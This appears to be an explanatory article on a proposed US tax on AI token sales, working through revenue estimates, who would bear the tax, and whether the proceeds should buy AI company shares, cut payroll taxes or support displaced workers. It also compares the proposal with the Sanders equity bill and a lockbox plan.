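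A tax could reassure investors if it made AI more acceptable to voters and prevented harsher measures. HedgeCo.Net mentions observers who thought less contested adoption of AI could benefit Bridgewater's investments. This is probably the best way to reconcile the memo with the proposal, but it works only if the political benefit outweighs a large and certain cost.

Some supporters of AI taxes would welcome lower investment. Ramzanali lists discouraging speculative investment as one use of taxes. If companies are building data centres that will never pay for themselves, a tax that prevents some of that construction saves money and electricity. But a government that planned to spend $600 billion in token tax revenue would need the industry's sales to keep growing.

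### Whether growth could outweigh the tax

AI prices have fallen so quickly that a 35% increase can look trivial. The cost of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell by around 90% in GPT-4's first 16 months on the market, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* At that pace, falling prices would cancel out the tax in about two months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis), the 2026 journal version of the earlier paper, puts the total fall in the price of a given level of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold.

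Growth in spending would also soon make up for the drop. If purchases fell by 26% and then grew by 47% a year, they would return to their old level in about nine months. So the tax would probably slow the industry's growth rather than shrink the industry for long.

But the $600 billion already includes that growth, and the tax would reduce purchases below that path. To collect the full $600 billion with an elasticity of 1, spending without the tax would have to grow faster, by 62% a year instead of 47% if the $600 billion is a four-year total, or by 98% instead of 84% if it is for 2030 alone.

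Cheaper tokens don't necessarily provide that extra growth, because a percentage tax collects less on each token as the price falls. With an elasticity just above 1, halving the price slightly more than doubles use, and total spending barely changes. Demirer and colleagues therefore see limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. But *State of AI* reports some evidence of the paradox for very cheap, fast models, which people use for far more tasks.

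The prices customers pay give more support to the optimists. According to a seminar summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), average prices, weighted by use, stayed relatively flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell. Customers seem to have moved to better models instead of keeping the savings. If that continues, spending can grow almost as fast as token use. Each year, an 84% rise in spending would then require about 84% more tokens, compared with 3.7 times as many if average prices halved.

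Better models could also make customers less sensitive to price. An employer that saves most of a salary by using AI has little reason to use less of it because of the tax. If most spending came from such customers, the elasticity might fall to 0.5 or lower, and the government would collect at least $516 billion before subtracting the revenue lost from other taxes. Spending on routine work such as sorting email is more likely to fall, because cheap models already do it well and many of the tasks are barely worth paying for.

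## Working out who pays

The owners of a company that pays a token tax may bear all, some, or none of its cost. Economists call the final distribution of that cost the tax's incidence. It depends largely on pass-through, the share of the tax that sellers add to their prices. The $444 billion estimate assumes that AI sellers would add the full tax to their prices.

### The company that sends in the tax

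Irwin and colleagues would have the AI company pay the tax. Ramzanali is less specific, listing "AI companies and enterprise users" as the payers of a token tax. In a competitive market, the final burden on each is the same whichever one is legally liable. Suppose tokens that used to cost a law firm $100 now cost it $125 including tax, and the AI company keeps $93. If the AI company is liable, it charges $125 and sends $32 to the Treasury. If the law firm is liable, it pays the AI company $93 and the Treasury $32.

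The choice of who remits the tax matters if one side can avoid it more easily. Airbnb agreed with many American local governments to collect lodging taxes that its hosts were supposed to pay. Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2021) studied how prices moved when collection began and inferred that hosts had been paying the tax on at most 24% of bookings. A token tax that thousands of businesses had to declare themselves would probably go partly unpaid too.

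At first, who pays also depends on existing contracts. Many business contracts quote prices before tax, so customers would pay a new sales tax immediately. If the law instead taxed the developer's revenue, the developer might have to absorb the cost until it could renegotiate.

### The buyers' share in a competitive market

The split depends on which side can more easily walk away. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price they receive rises by 1%. Suppose the government imposes a small tax. Buyers' purchases fall by their part of the tax times the demand elasticity, and the amount sellers offer falls by their part times the supply elasticity. The two falls have to be equal, so:

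buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear 75% of the tax. The formula is exact only for small taxes. At a tax rate of 35%, the same elasticities produce the law firm's prices above, and buyers bear about 78%.

| Supply elasticity | Buyers' share, demand elasticity 0.5 | Buyers' share, demand elasticity 1 |
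|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed capacity) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Demand elasticities for AI are probably between 0.5 and a little over 1, so most of the uncertainty is about supply.

### Scarce computing capacity

Computing capacity is currently short. In a June 2026 letter, *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, Jensen expected a "massive supply/demand imbalance" to persist well into 2027 and beyond. In a September note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, *The Economics Work, but the Politics May Not*, Shah (2026) found that demand for computing still exceeded supply.

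When capacity is fixed and full, its owners bear the tax. Suppose a data centre sells everything it can process at $100 a unit. If it added the whole tax and charged $135, an elasticity of 1 would leave 26% of its machines idle. Idle machines earn almost nothing, so competing owners would cut their prices until all the machines were in use again. Customers would pay $100 including tax, as before, and the owner would keep $74. Across the industry, the government would still collect $444 billion, but from the owners.

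However, Jensen describes some of the shortage as rationing, meaning some customers can't buy all they want at today's price. If customers would still fill the data centre at $120, the owner can charge $120 including tax and keep $89. The rationing then ends, and buyers bear about two-thirds of the tax.

Foreign customers also make it easier for owners to pass on a tax that covers only American use. A data centre in Virginia can serve a company in Berlin tax-free, so its owner won't accept $74 from a company in Ohio while the German one pays more. Suppose Americans make up half of world demand, the elasticity is 1 and world capacity is fixed. The price before tax then falls to $87. Americans pay $117.50 with the tax and buy 15% less. AI becomes cheaper abroad, where customers pay $87 and buy 15% more.

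These results hold only while capacity is fixed. Lower returns lead companies to build fewer data centres, and prices then rise until building is worthwhile again. So owners would probably bear much of the tax in its first year or two, but buyers would probably bear most of it by the end of the decade. The shift will take longer if electricity shortages keep limiting construction.

### Market power and prices below cost

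The formula assumes that no seller can set its own price. But a few developers dominate the market for the best models, and a company with market power may pass on more or less of a tax than the formula predicts.

Suppose a developer has no close rivals, spends $40 to serve each unit and charges $100, its most profitable price. If customers stay equally sensitive to price as it rises, the developer does best to charge $135 after the tax is imposed, passing the whole tax on to buyers. If demand is a straight line, customers become more sensitive as the price rises. The developer then does best to charge $107 and keep $79 after tax, so buyers bear only a quarter of the tax. Nobody knows which of these cases better describes demand for AI.

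The developer's profit falls by about 40% in both cases. When it raises the price to $135, it earns as much on each unit as before but sells 39% fewer units. Passing the whole tax on to customers therefore doesn't protect shareholders, and a developer would have good reason to oppose the tax even if it planned to do so.

Competition would limit how much of the tax each developer could absorb, but it wouldn't stop them all from raising prices. A developer can raise its price by 35% without losing customers to rivals that owe the same tax and raise their prices by as much. It could still lose customers to untaxed AI, such as open-weight models running on their own machines.

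Some developers also sell at least part of their service below cost to win customers. Suppose a subscription costs $24 a month to provide and sells for $20. If the developer keeps the price at $20 including tax, it receives $14.81 and its monthly loss grows from $4 to more than $9. Its investors are then paying the tax, which they might do for a while. Jensen argued in *The AI Capex Boom Is Shifting* that only a loss of belief in the prize, not a fall in share prices, would stop the leading companies from spending.

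But if the AI laboratories run short of capital, as he warned on Bridgewater's July call, they can't absorb a 35% tax for long. Google can cover losses on AI with search advertising revenue, so a tax might help Google take customers from developers with no other business.

### AI companies and their suppliers

The shareholders who would lose include founders, employees paid in stock, pension funds and the cloud companies that have invested in the developers. Some are abroad, so Americans would not bear all of the sellers' share of the tax.

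A developer can push part of its loss onto its suppliers. Suppose it has $100 of sales and pays $60 to rent computers, which leaves $40 for staff, research and profit. If scarcity prevents it from raising prices, it keeps $74 of its sales after tax and has only $14 left after rent. It can't keep up its research on that, so it will demand lower rent. A long rental contract would delay the rent cut.

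The cloud company in turn can order fewer chips or ask for lower prices. Nvidia has room to cut prices, because it keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, though it could sell the chips abroad instead. Owners of finished data centres have fewer options because they cannot undo their purchases. *How We're Processing AI's More Dangerous Phase* describes "existential pressure to invest as fast as physically possible" behind the four technology giants' $650 billion of investment in 2026. Much of the equipment bought with that money would still be in use when a token tax began.

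### A business with a $1 million AI bill

The table uses the example of a company that spends $1 million a year on AI and keeps using the same amount. It measures pass-through by comparing the rise in the company's bill with the full 35%.

| | Full pass-through | Half pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Company's bill including tax | $1,350,000 | $1,175,000 |
| Extra cost | $350,000 | $175,000 |
| Extra cost after deduction at 21% | $276,500 | $138,250 |
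| Seller receives | $1,000,000 | $870,370 |
| Token tax collected | $350,000 | $304,630 |

At half pass-through, the seller cuts its own price by about 13%, which also reduces the tax. The half pass-through column has the same prices as the example where Americans make up half of world demand.

The deduction is worth 21% only to a corporation with taxable profits. A start-up losing money gets nothing from it right away. A law partnership's profits are taxed as its partners' personal income, so partners paying the top federal rate of 37% would bear $220,500 of the $350,000.

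The company would probably use less AI instead of paying the whole $350,000. With an elasticity of 1 and full pass-through, its bill stays at $1 million, of which $259,000 is tax, but it gets 26% less AI. Before any deduction, the company loses about $300,000, made up of the tax and another $41,000 from giving up work that was worth doing at the old price but not at the new one. Economists call that $41,000 a deadweight loss because nobody receives it, and Irwin and colleagues want researchers to measure this loss for token taxes. Here it is about 16 cents for each dollar collected.

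The tax would hurt most where AI makes up a large share of costs. A manufacturer and a software firm that resells AI might each have a $1 million AI bill and owe $350,000 in tax. If the manufacturer had $20 million of sales and $2 million of profit, absorbing the tax would take 17.5% of its pre-tax profit. If the software firm had $2 million of sales and $300,000 of profit, the tax would exceed its profit. To cover the tax, the software firm would have to raise its prices by 17.5%, compared with 1.75% for the manufacturer.

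### The customers of those businesses

Companies can raise prices more easily if their competitors owe the same tax. If AI made up 2% of every insurer's costs and all of them passed on the tax, premiums would rise by about 0.7%. An insurer that recovers the whole $350,000 from its customers doesn't benefit from the deduction, because the extra premiums are taxable.

Most businesses that use AI currently compete with others that don't. Jensen cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 20% of American firms reported using AI in any business function over the previous two weeks. An accounting firm that uses AI would find it hard to raise its prices to cover the tax if a competitor doesn't use AI and so doesn't pay it. The firm would have to accept a smaller saving from AI instead. As more firms adopt AI, more of the tax would reach consumers through higher prices.

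If a $600 billion tax ultimately fell entirely on the roughly 130 million American households, it would cost each about $4,600 in 2030, or about $1,150 a year if the $600 billion is a four-year total. These figures don't account for reduced AI use, the share of the tax borne by foreign buyers and shareholders, or any benefits paid from the proceeds. They include households' losses as workers and shareholders as well as consumers.

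### Workers on both sides

A tax on business use would protect some jobs by making the worker cheaper than the AI. An employee on an $80,000 salary costs an employer about $86,000 including payroll tax. With full pass-through, the tax would make that employee cheaper if the AI costs between about $64,000 and $86,000 before tax. At half pass-through, the range narrows to $73,000–$86,000. The $5,000 system in the earlier example would still be far cheaper than the employee after the tax.

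Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks a tax on computing power is worth considering because it could slow automation. A Cato Institute (2026) article quotes him calling such a tax "a sensible policy lever". Michel argues that taxing AI to help the American worker "would do the opposite".

Workers who use AI are worse off when it costs more. Suppose an accountant's employer spends $3,000 a year on AI for her, which lets her do another $10,000 of client work. The tax adds $1,050, so the net gain falls from $7,000 to $5,950. The employer would still buy the AI, but it would have less money for her raise and might drop the least valuable uses. A freelance programmer with a $200 monthly subscription would pay another $840 a year out of her own income, before any deduction.

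For now, the evidence is closer to Michel's view. In the Census survey that Jensen cites, more than 90% of firms using AI said it had not affected their employment over the previous six months. Among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. Jensen also notes rising demand for software engineers and other people with AI skills. A tax introduced now would therefore mostly raise costs at firms that have not cut jobs because of AI.

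But the survey can miss jobs lost at competitors, or among freelancers whose clients switched to AI. The balance could also change quickly. Jensen called labour displacement one of the most plausible downside risks, though he thought it was unlikely to escalate during 2026.

### Subscribers, small firms and public bodies

If providers passed the full tax on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would cost $84 more a year, and most subscribers could not deduct the increase. Irwin and colleagues compare such price rises to tariffs, whose cost businesses pass on to consumers. They warn that higher prices could shut out people who can barely afford AI and widen the digital divide.

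The developer could also keep the price at $20 and cut usage limits by about a quarter, since it would receive $14.81 after tax. The subscriber would bear the tax without seeing a higher price, and official price statistics might miss the change. If the tax covered free chatbots, their users might see more advertising or lower limits.

Irwin and colleagues' proposed revenue threshold would exempt small sellers of AI, but not small businesses that buy it from large sellers. A design studio with a $12,000 annual AI bill would probably pay the list price plus the tax, which would add $4,200, or 35%. A bank can threaten to run open-weight models itself, so a developer might absorb half the tax to keep it as a customer, in which case the bank's AI costs would rise by 17.5%.

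Schools and nonprofit hospitals generally owe no income tax, so a deduction is worthless to them. A school district that spends $200,000 a year on AI would pay another $70,000, roughly a teacher's salary. A hospital can't simply raise its prices to cover the tax, because Medicare sets most of its payment for a hospital stay in advance. The hospital would have to spend less elsewhere until Medicare raised its rates.

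When a federal agency buys AI, the government would pay the tax to itself and raise no net revenue. A state university would pay it with state money, which would go to the federal government. Congress exempts state and local governments from several federal excise taxes, including the fuel tax, and could exempt them from this one too. Neither press account mentions such an exemption in Bridgewater's proposal.

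### Evidence from taxes on digital services

The closest existing taxes are digital services taxes, which several countries charge on large technology companies' revenue from local users. Like a token tax, they apply to sales rather than profits, and they mostly cover online advertising and marketplaces. Companies have often responded by openly charging their customers more:

| Country and year of the increase | Tax rate | The company's response |
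|---|---|---|
| France, 2019 | 3% | Amazon raised marketplace sellers' fees by 3%, typically from 15% of a sale to 15.45% |
| Britain, 2020 | 2% | Google added 2% to advertisers' bills |
| Austria, 2020 | 5% | Google added 5% to advertisers' bills |
| Turkey, 2020 | 7.5% | Google added 5% to advertisers' bills |

Except in Turkey, these increases appear to pass the full tax on to customers, but an added fee may overstate what customers bear. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, and advertisers who know they will pay an extra 2% can bid 2% less. Advertising space is limited, like computing capacity in a shortage, so Google may have borne more of the tax than it appears.

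In 2019 the French tax arm of Deloitte forecast that consumers would bear 55% of France's digital services tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large technology companies 5%. A technology trade group commissioned the study, and the figures come from a model, not observed prices.

Changes in trade offer indirect evidence of who pays. *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026) reports that Hebous and colleagues found in 2026 that countries adopting digital services taxes imported less of the affected services relative to other services. Higher prices would have this effect, but so would sellers withdrawing from the market. The paper also estimates how tax rules affect digital trade, but cautions that its estimates don't establish who ultimately bears a tax.

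Online betting provides a better measurement. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) examines Germany's 5% tax on sports bets by comparing the odds that taxed and untaxed betting agencies offered on the same kinds of events, since worse odds mean a higher price for the bettor. Pass-through rose to about 70% over the first four quarters and then stayed around 80%. It was close to 100% with a stricter comparison group, limited to agencies operating from websites for other countries. The tax raised considerable revenue even though many of the agencies operated from abroad.

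If AI sellers passed on 80% of the tax, the company with the $1 million bill would pay $280,000 more, or about $221,000 after the deduction. An 80% share is a reasonable guess for a market with enough computing capacity. However, all of these taxes are far below 35%, and AI sellers, unlike betting agencies, need more data centres to expand. While capacity is short, AI sellers' customers would probably pay less of the tax than the betting evidence implies.

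### Bridgewater's own interests

Bridgewater acknowledges that it would be subject to the tax. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the firm launched a fund with almost $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. The fund relies on technology that Bridgewater built, so the firm's tax bill would depend partly on whether the law covered internal use.

That bill would probably be small for a firm that Hedgeweek describes as a "$100bn-plus hedge fund". If Bridgewater spent $20 million a year on taxable AI, its bill would be $7 million at full pass-through. If its funds held $5 billion of AI-related shares, a 1% rise in those shares would be worth $50 million, mostly to its clients.

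The observers in HedgeCo.Net's report were probably right that smoother AI adoption could benefit Bridgewater. In its outlook for 2026, the firm had already listed "a political backlash against AI that hurts investors" among the year's possible risks and warned that government action could erode the early gains from investing in AI. A tax that made AI more popular could reduce both risks. If the government spent the proceeds on AI shares, its purchases would also tend to raise the price of any that Bridgewater already owned.

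The tax would hurt those investments too, because it would reduce AI companies' profits. But Bridgewater can also bet on falling prices, so its interests depend on what it holds at the time. It doesn't publish its full positions. In the fine print of Jensen's June letter, Bridgewater discloses that it may have a significant financial interest in the securities it discusses and that its positions may differ from its published conclusions.

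## Spending the money on shares or on tax cuts for workers

If American households bore all of a $600 billion tax, it would cost them about $4,600 each on average. Sharing the revenue equally among 340 million people would give each person $1,765, or about $4,600 for an average household. The average household would therefore roughly break even, and others would gain or lose depending on how they differ from it. If the burden were proportional to household spending, a couple who spend half the average would lose $2,300 and get back $3,530, while a couple who spend twice the average would lose $9,200 for the same payment.

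If the $600 billion is a four-year total, each person's share is about $441 a year. Lower AI use and lost revenue from other taxes would reduce the total to $337 billion, or $991 a person. That is $248 a year if the total covers four years.

### Three uses for the same dollar

Suppose Congress had the full $600 billion in one year and spent all of it on one of Bridgewater's three suggested uses. It could give everyone $1,765 of shares in AI companies. It could instead cut the combined payroll tax by a third, from 15.3% of wages to 10.2%, or pay $30,000 each to 20 million displaced workers. The choice matters a great deal to any one person:

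| What one person receives | Shares for everyone | Payroll tax cut | Support for the displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker earning $80,000 | $1,765 | $4,080 | nothing |
| Worker earning $30,000 | $1,765 | $1,530 | nothing |
| Pensioner | $1,765 | nothing | nothing |
| Worker who lost a job to AI | $1,765 | nothing | $30,000 |

The tax cut column is based on the assumption that employers pass on their half of the cut as higher pay. If Congress split the money equally among the three uses, everyone would get $588 in shares, the payroll tax would fall by 1.7 percentage points and each displaced worker would get $10,000. If the $600 billion is a four-year total, each of those amounts would be a quarter as large.

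A public fund could keep the shares and use only the returns to cut taxes for workers. If it paid out 4% a year, $600 billion of shares would produce $24 billion, only enough to cut the payroll tax by 0.2 percentage points.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Vinod Khosla have both called for drastic cuts to taxes on workers, according to a sceptical commentary in Fortune (2026). But the payroll tax pays for Social Security, so Congress would have to replace any revenue it cut. In 2011 and 2012, it lowered the workers' half of the tax by two percentage points and made up the difference from general revenue. If token tax revenue filled the gap permanently, pensions would depend partly on how much companies spent on AI.

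Support for displaced workers is the most closely targeted of the three uses, and it may need far less than $600 billion. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes protecting workers against disruption from AI and, judging by the title, considers the plan affordable. The cost depends mainly on how many people qualify, and it is often hard to tell whether someone lost a job because of AI or a weak market.

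### The stake that $600 billion would buy

The size of the public's stake depends on which companies count as "leading". In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz valued a 50% stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion in the summer of 2026. That puts the whole group at about $14 trillion, of which $600 billion would buy 4.3%. They also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each planned to go public that autumn at about $1 trillion. If the government bought shares only in those two, $600 billion would buy 30% of each.

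The wider group presumably includes companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, so citizens would own a good deal of search advertising and office software as well as AI. The narrower purchase would be hard to carry out because a newly listed company usually sells only a small part of itself to the public. If OpenAI and Anthropic each sold a tenth, $200 billion of shares would be available to trade, and the government would have to persuade founders, employees and early investors to sell the rest.

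Share prices will also change before the government has the money. If the $14 trillion group gained 20% a year, it would be worth $29 trillion after four years, and $600 billion would buy about 2% of it.

### Jensen's case for shares over cash

According to Hedgeweek, Jensen argues that shares would give people more economic participation than government cash payments would, and that politicians would have less say over how and when people benefit.

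If people can sell their shares, receiving $1,765 of them is equivalent to receiving $1,765 in cash, which they could use to buy the same shares. Shares give people more than cash only if they hold them, the price rises and they would not have bought them otherwise. The last condition holds for many Americans, since a large minority own no stock. But few leading AI companies pay much in dividends. At a yield of 0.5%, the shares would bring in about $9 a year, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from selling them at a higher price.

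Shares might also work as insurance. If AI replaces workers because it is so capable, AI companies may become far more valuable just as people need the money. But even if the shares rose tenfold, $1,765 would become only $17,650, which is less than three months' pay for someone earning $80,000 a year.

The second claim is stronger, because a one-time gift of property doesn't need the yearly vote that a cash programme usually does. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment. He could not have taken back shares that Alaskans already held in their own names.

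Still, politicians would decide which companies' shares to buy, and a company that narrowly missed the list would have a strong reason to lobby for a place on it. They would also set the tax rate each year and could redirect the revenue before any shares were bought. Jensen's argument applies only to shares people already own, not to those they expect to get later.

### Selling, voting and falling prices

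If people can sell their shares immediately, those with urgent bills will, and the programme becomes a cash payment with brokerage costs. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them quickly, and a few buyers built up large stakes. A ban on selling would prevent this, but someone who lost a job to AI couldn't use the shares to pay rent. Congress could allow early sales after a layoff, but officials would have to decide who qualified, which would bring back some of the control that Jensen wants to remove.

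Congress has approved investment accounts with a lock-up before. Under the 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18. The accounts hold broad funds of American shares, so no one has to pick individual companies.

Someone with $1,765 of shares would own about one eight-billionth of the $14 trillion group, so few people would bother to vote. If a fund manager held the shares for them, the manager would probably cast the votes. A 4.3% block is large enough for executives to notice but too small to control a company, especially where founders hold special shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its stock.

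Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, rejected direct distribution because it would give up the public's influence over how the companies behave, according to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. In the press accounts, Bridgewater does not say who would vote the shares. This matters little if the purpose is only to share wealth, but the firm also worries about a few companies holding too much power, and scattered shareholders would do almost nothing about that.

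*What happens if the price falls.* A person whose shares halved would have $883 left, and the government would face pressure to make up the loss. If the shares fall because AI disappoints, most people keep their jobs. The worst outcome for a worker is losing the job because AI works very well, while competition keeps AI cheap and the AI companies earn little. Windfall Trust points out that the profits could go to the laboratories' suppliers or to businesses that adopt AI, and that consumers might capture most of the benefit through lower prices. It suggests a wider range of shares to reduce the risk.

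Jensen warned of the same danger in July when he spoke about cheaper models. A fund that owned the whole American stock market would protect citizens from it better than one that owned only the leading AI companies, but it would gain less if those companies succeeded.

### Whether the purchases would support the industry

Critics in HedgeCo.Net's report asked whether government share purchases would be further public support for AI companies. The answer depends on two opposite effects on the companies' share prices. The tax pushes prices down by lowering expected profits, while the purchases push them up by adding a large buyer.

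To compare the two options, suppose that investors pay $25 for each dollar of lasting annual profit, and that the government's share purchases raise the companies' total value by the amount spent. In this example, the tax raises $150 billion a year for four years, and the government spends all of it on shares.

| Lasting fall in annual profit after tax | Effect of lower profits on value | Effect of the purchases | Net effect |
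|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | −$250 billion | +$600 billion | +$350 billion |
| $24 billion | −$600 billion | +$600 billion | none |
| $60 billion | −$1,500 billion | +$600 billion | −$900 billion |

Existing owners therefore gain if customers bear nearly all of the tax, and lose if it cuts annual profits by more than about a sixth of what it raises. The second case seems more likely, because even a developer that passes the whole tax on to customers sells less. But the effect of share purchases on prices is very uncertain. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar moved into the American stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, and many economists would expect a much smaller increase.

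American companies bought back about $1.1 trillion of their own stock in 2025, according to Forward Future's *A tax system built on labor*. Those purchases did not disrupt the market, so spending $150 billion a year on shares probably would not either. Spending $600 billion in one year on the stock of a handful of companies would be a much larger shock relative to the shares available.

The effect would also vary between companies. If the government bought shares in proportion to market value, most of the money would go to the largest companies, while the tax would fall on those that sell the most AI. A very large company that makes its money from advertising could owe little token tax, yet its owners would gain when the government bought billions of dollars of its stock. A developer with no business besides AI would pay far more tax relative to its size.

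Investors who expected the purchases would buy first and sell to the government at the higher price. If the government's buying raised share prices by 4.3% and they fell back when it stopped, each citizen would lose about $73 of the $1,765, and that money would go to the people who had sold. Owners who never sold would see their shares rise and then return to their earlier value.

All of this assumes that the government buys shares from other investors, so the companies receive nothing. If it bought newly issued shares, the money would go to the companies, which would help them if they run short of capital, as Bridgewater expects. A developer that lost $10 billion to the tax and then sold $10 billion of new shares to the government would have as much cash as before. The purchase would support the industry, but the public would get part of the company in return, which it wouldn't with a grant.

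The purchases could also change how the government treats AI companies. Windfall Trust warns that a government with a stake in AI laboratories may protect their profits and favour them over competitors. Giving the shares to citizens would weaken that motive, since the Treasury would own none of them, but a government that relies on a token tax would still want AI sales to grow.

### The Sanders bill

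Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would take the shares without paying for them. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The idea came from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed in the Columbia Journal of Tax Law that the most important AI companies pay a new tax "with stock, not cash". They repeat the phrase in *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

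The companies would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. For the public to own half of a company with 100 million shares, the company would have to issue another 100 million. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each owner's stake in the company would halve. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the existing owners' combined stake would fall to $500 billion.

| | Bridgewater | Sanders |
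|---|---|---|
| How the public gets shares | The government buys them with token tax revenue | Companies issue them to a public fund |
| Who bears the cost | AI customers and AI companies' owners | Existing shareholders |
| Value of the shares | Up to $600 billion, or $1,765 a person | About $7 trillion, or $20,600 a person |
| Who holds them | Citizens | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Who votes | Not specified | The fund, which also gets board seats |

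The bill avoids the loop between taxes and share prices. It doesn't raise the price of tokens, add a buyer to the market, or take cash from companies that are short of it. It also reaches foreign shareholders, who would bear only a small part of a tax on American AI use. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $820.

But $7 trillion is half of what investors thought the companies were worth without the tax. Windfall Trust argues that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, and that investors might leave early to avoid it. The public's half would then be worth less. New investors, whom the laboratories need, would be especially wary. A 50% stake, unlike a 4.3% stake, would also let the government block almost any decision.

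Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer part of this. The bill would put the shares under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, a bipartisan body modelled on the Federal Reserve, to limit politicians' influence over the fund. They also defend collecting the tax in shares by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. In their journal article they preferred that the fund borrow against its shares and never trade them, but their later essay says it could regularly sell some.

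Jensen's objection to political control is stronger against Sanders's fund than against shares in citizens' own accounts. The law would require the fund to make payments, but a later Congress could change their amount or purpose, as Alaska's politicians have done.

Two of President Trump's former advisers disagree about the bill. Steve Bannon, once his chief strategist, also wants companies to hand over half their equity, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, used that phrase for the Sanders plan and warned against nationalisation. Trump and Altman prefer voluntary stakes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suspect that companies would use those stakes to buy favours, and expect them to carry no voting rights. Roytburg's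 *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (2026) recounts that Michael Bloomberg also attacked Trump's version, writing that it would make George Orwell blush. The public seems keener. Diamant's *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) cites a finding that nearly seven in ten Americans would make AI companies share their gains.

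Warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, are a milder way to get a stake. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* proposes a plan combining them with a token tax. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the government receives a warrant to buy it at $300. If the price reaches $500, the warrant is worth $200. If the price never passes $300, the warrant is worth nothing and the owners lose nothing. The public gets paid only if AI companies become extremely valuable, which is when the plan's supporters expect the most people to need help.

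### Weinberg's proposal to collect first

The Citizens Union plan specifies in advance when payments would begin and what the money would fund. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, thinks this is a mistake. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he argues that nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest, or when, so Congress should start the tax now and design the support later. Until then, the money would sit in a "lockbox" outside the normal budget, reserved by law for displaced workers.

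Weinberg's example is a 10% surcharge on token charges, which he says roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay it. A 10% tax on the base implied by Bridgewater's estimate would raise about $171 billion. If that were the four-year total, it would cover $30,000 each for 5.7 million people.

The proposal chooses one of the three competing uses. It is also right to collect the tax early if mass layoffs come suddenly, because if Congress waited until then to pass it, no money would have been saved. However, the government can borrow in an emergency, as it did to pay for extra unemployment benefits in 2020, and tax afterwards. Saving in advance is worth more if the government would have to pay high interest rates to borrow during the layoffs.

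The money in Weinberg's lockbox would also have to be held in some asset. Social Security holds its reserves in Treasury bonds, so the government has borrowed and spent the money and must find it again when pensions fall due. If the lockbox also held Treasury bonds, the savings would be real only if Congress borrowed less from everyone else in the meantime. If it held AI shares, it would be a version of Bridgewater's plan with displaced workers as the only beneficiaries.

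Customers would pay from the first day, but no one would receive anything until Congress agreed on the rules. Few firms in the Census survey reported that AI had changed their employment, so a short delay would hurt few workers. The greater risk is that later Congresses could vote to spend the $171 billion balance on something else, because it would have no agreed recipients.
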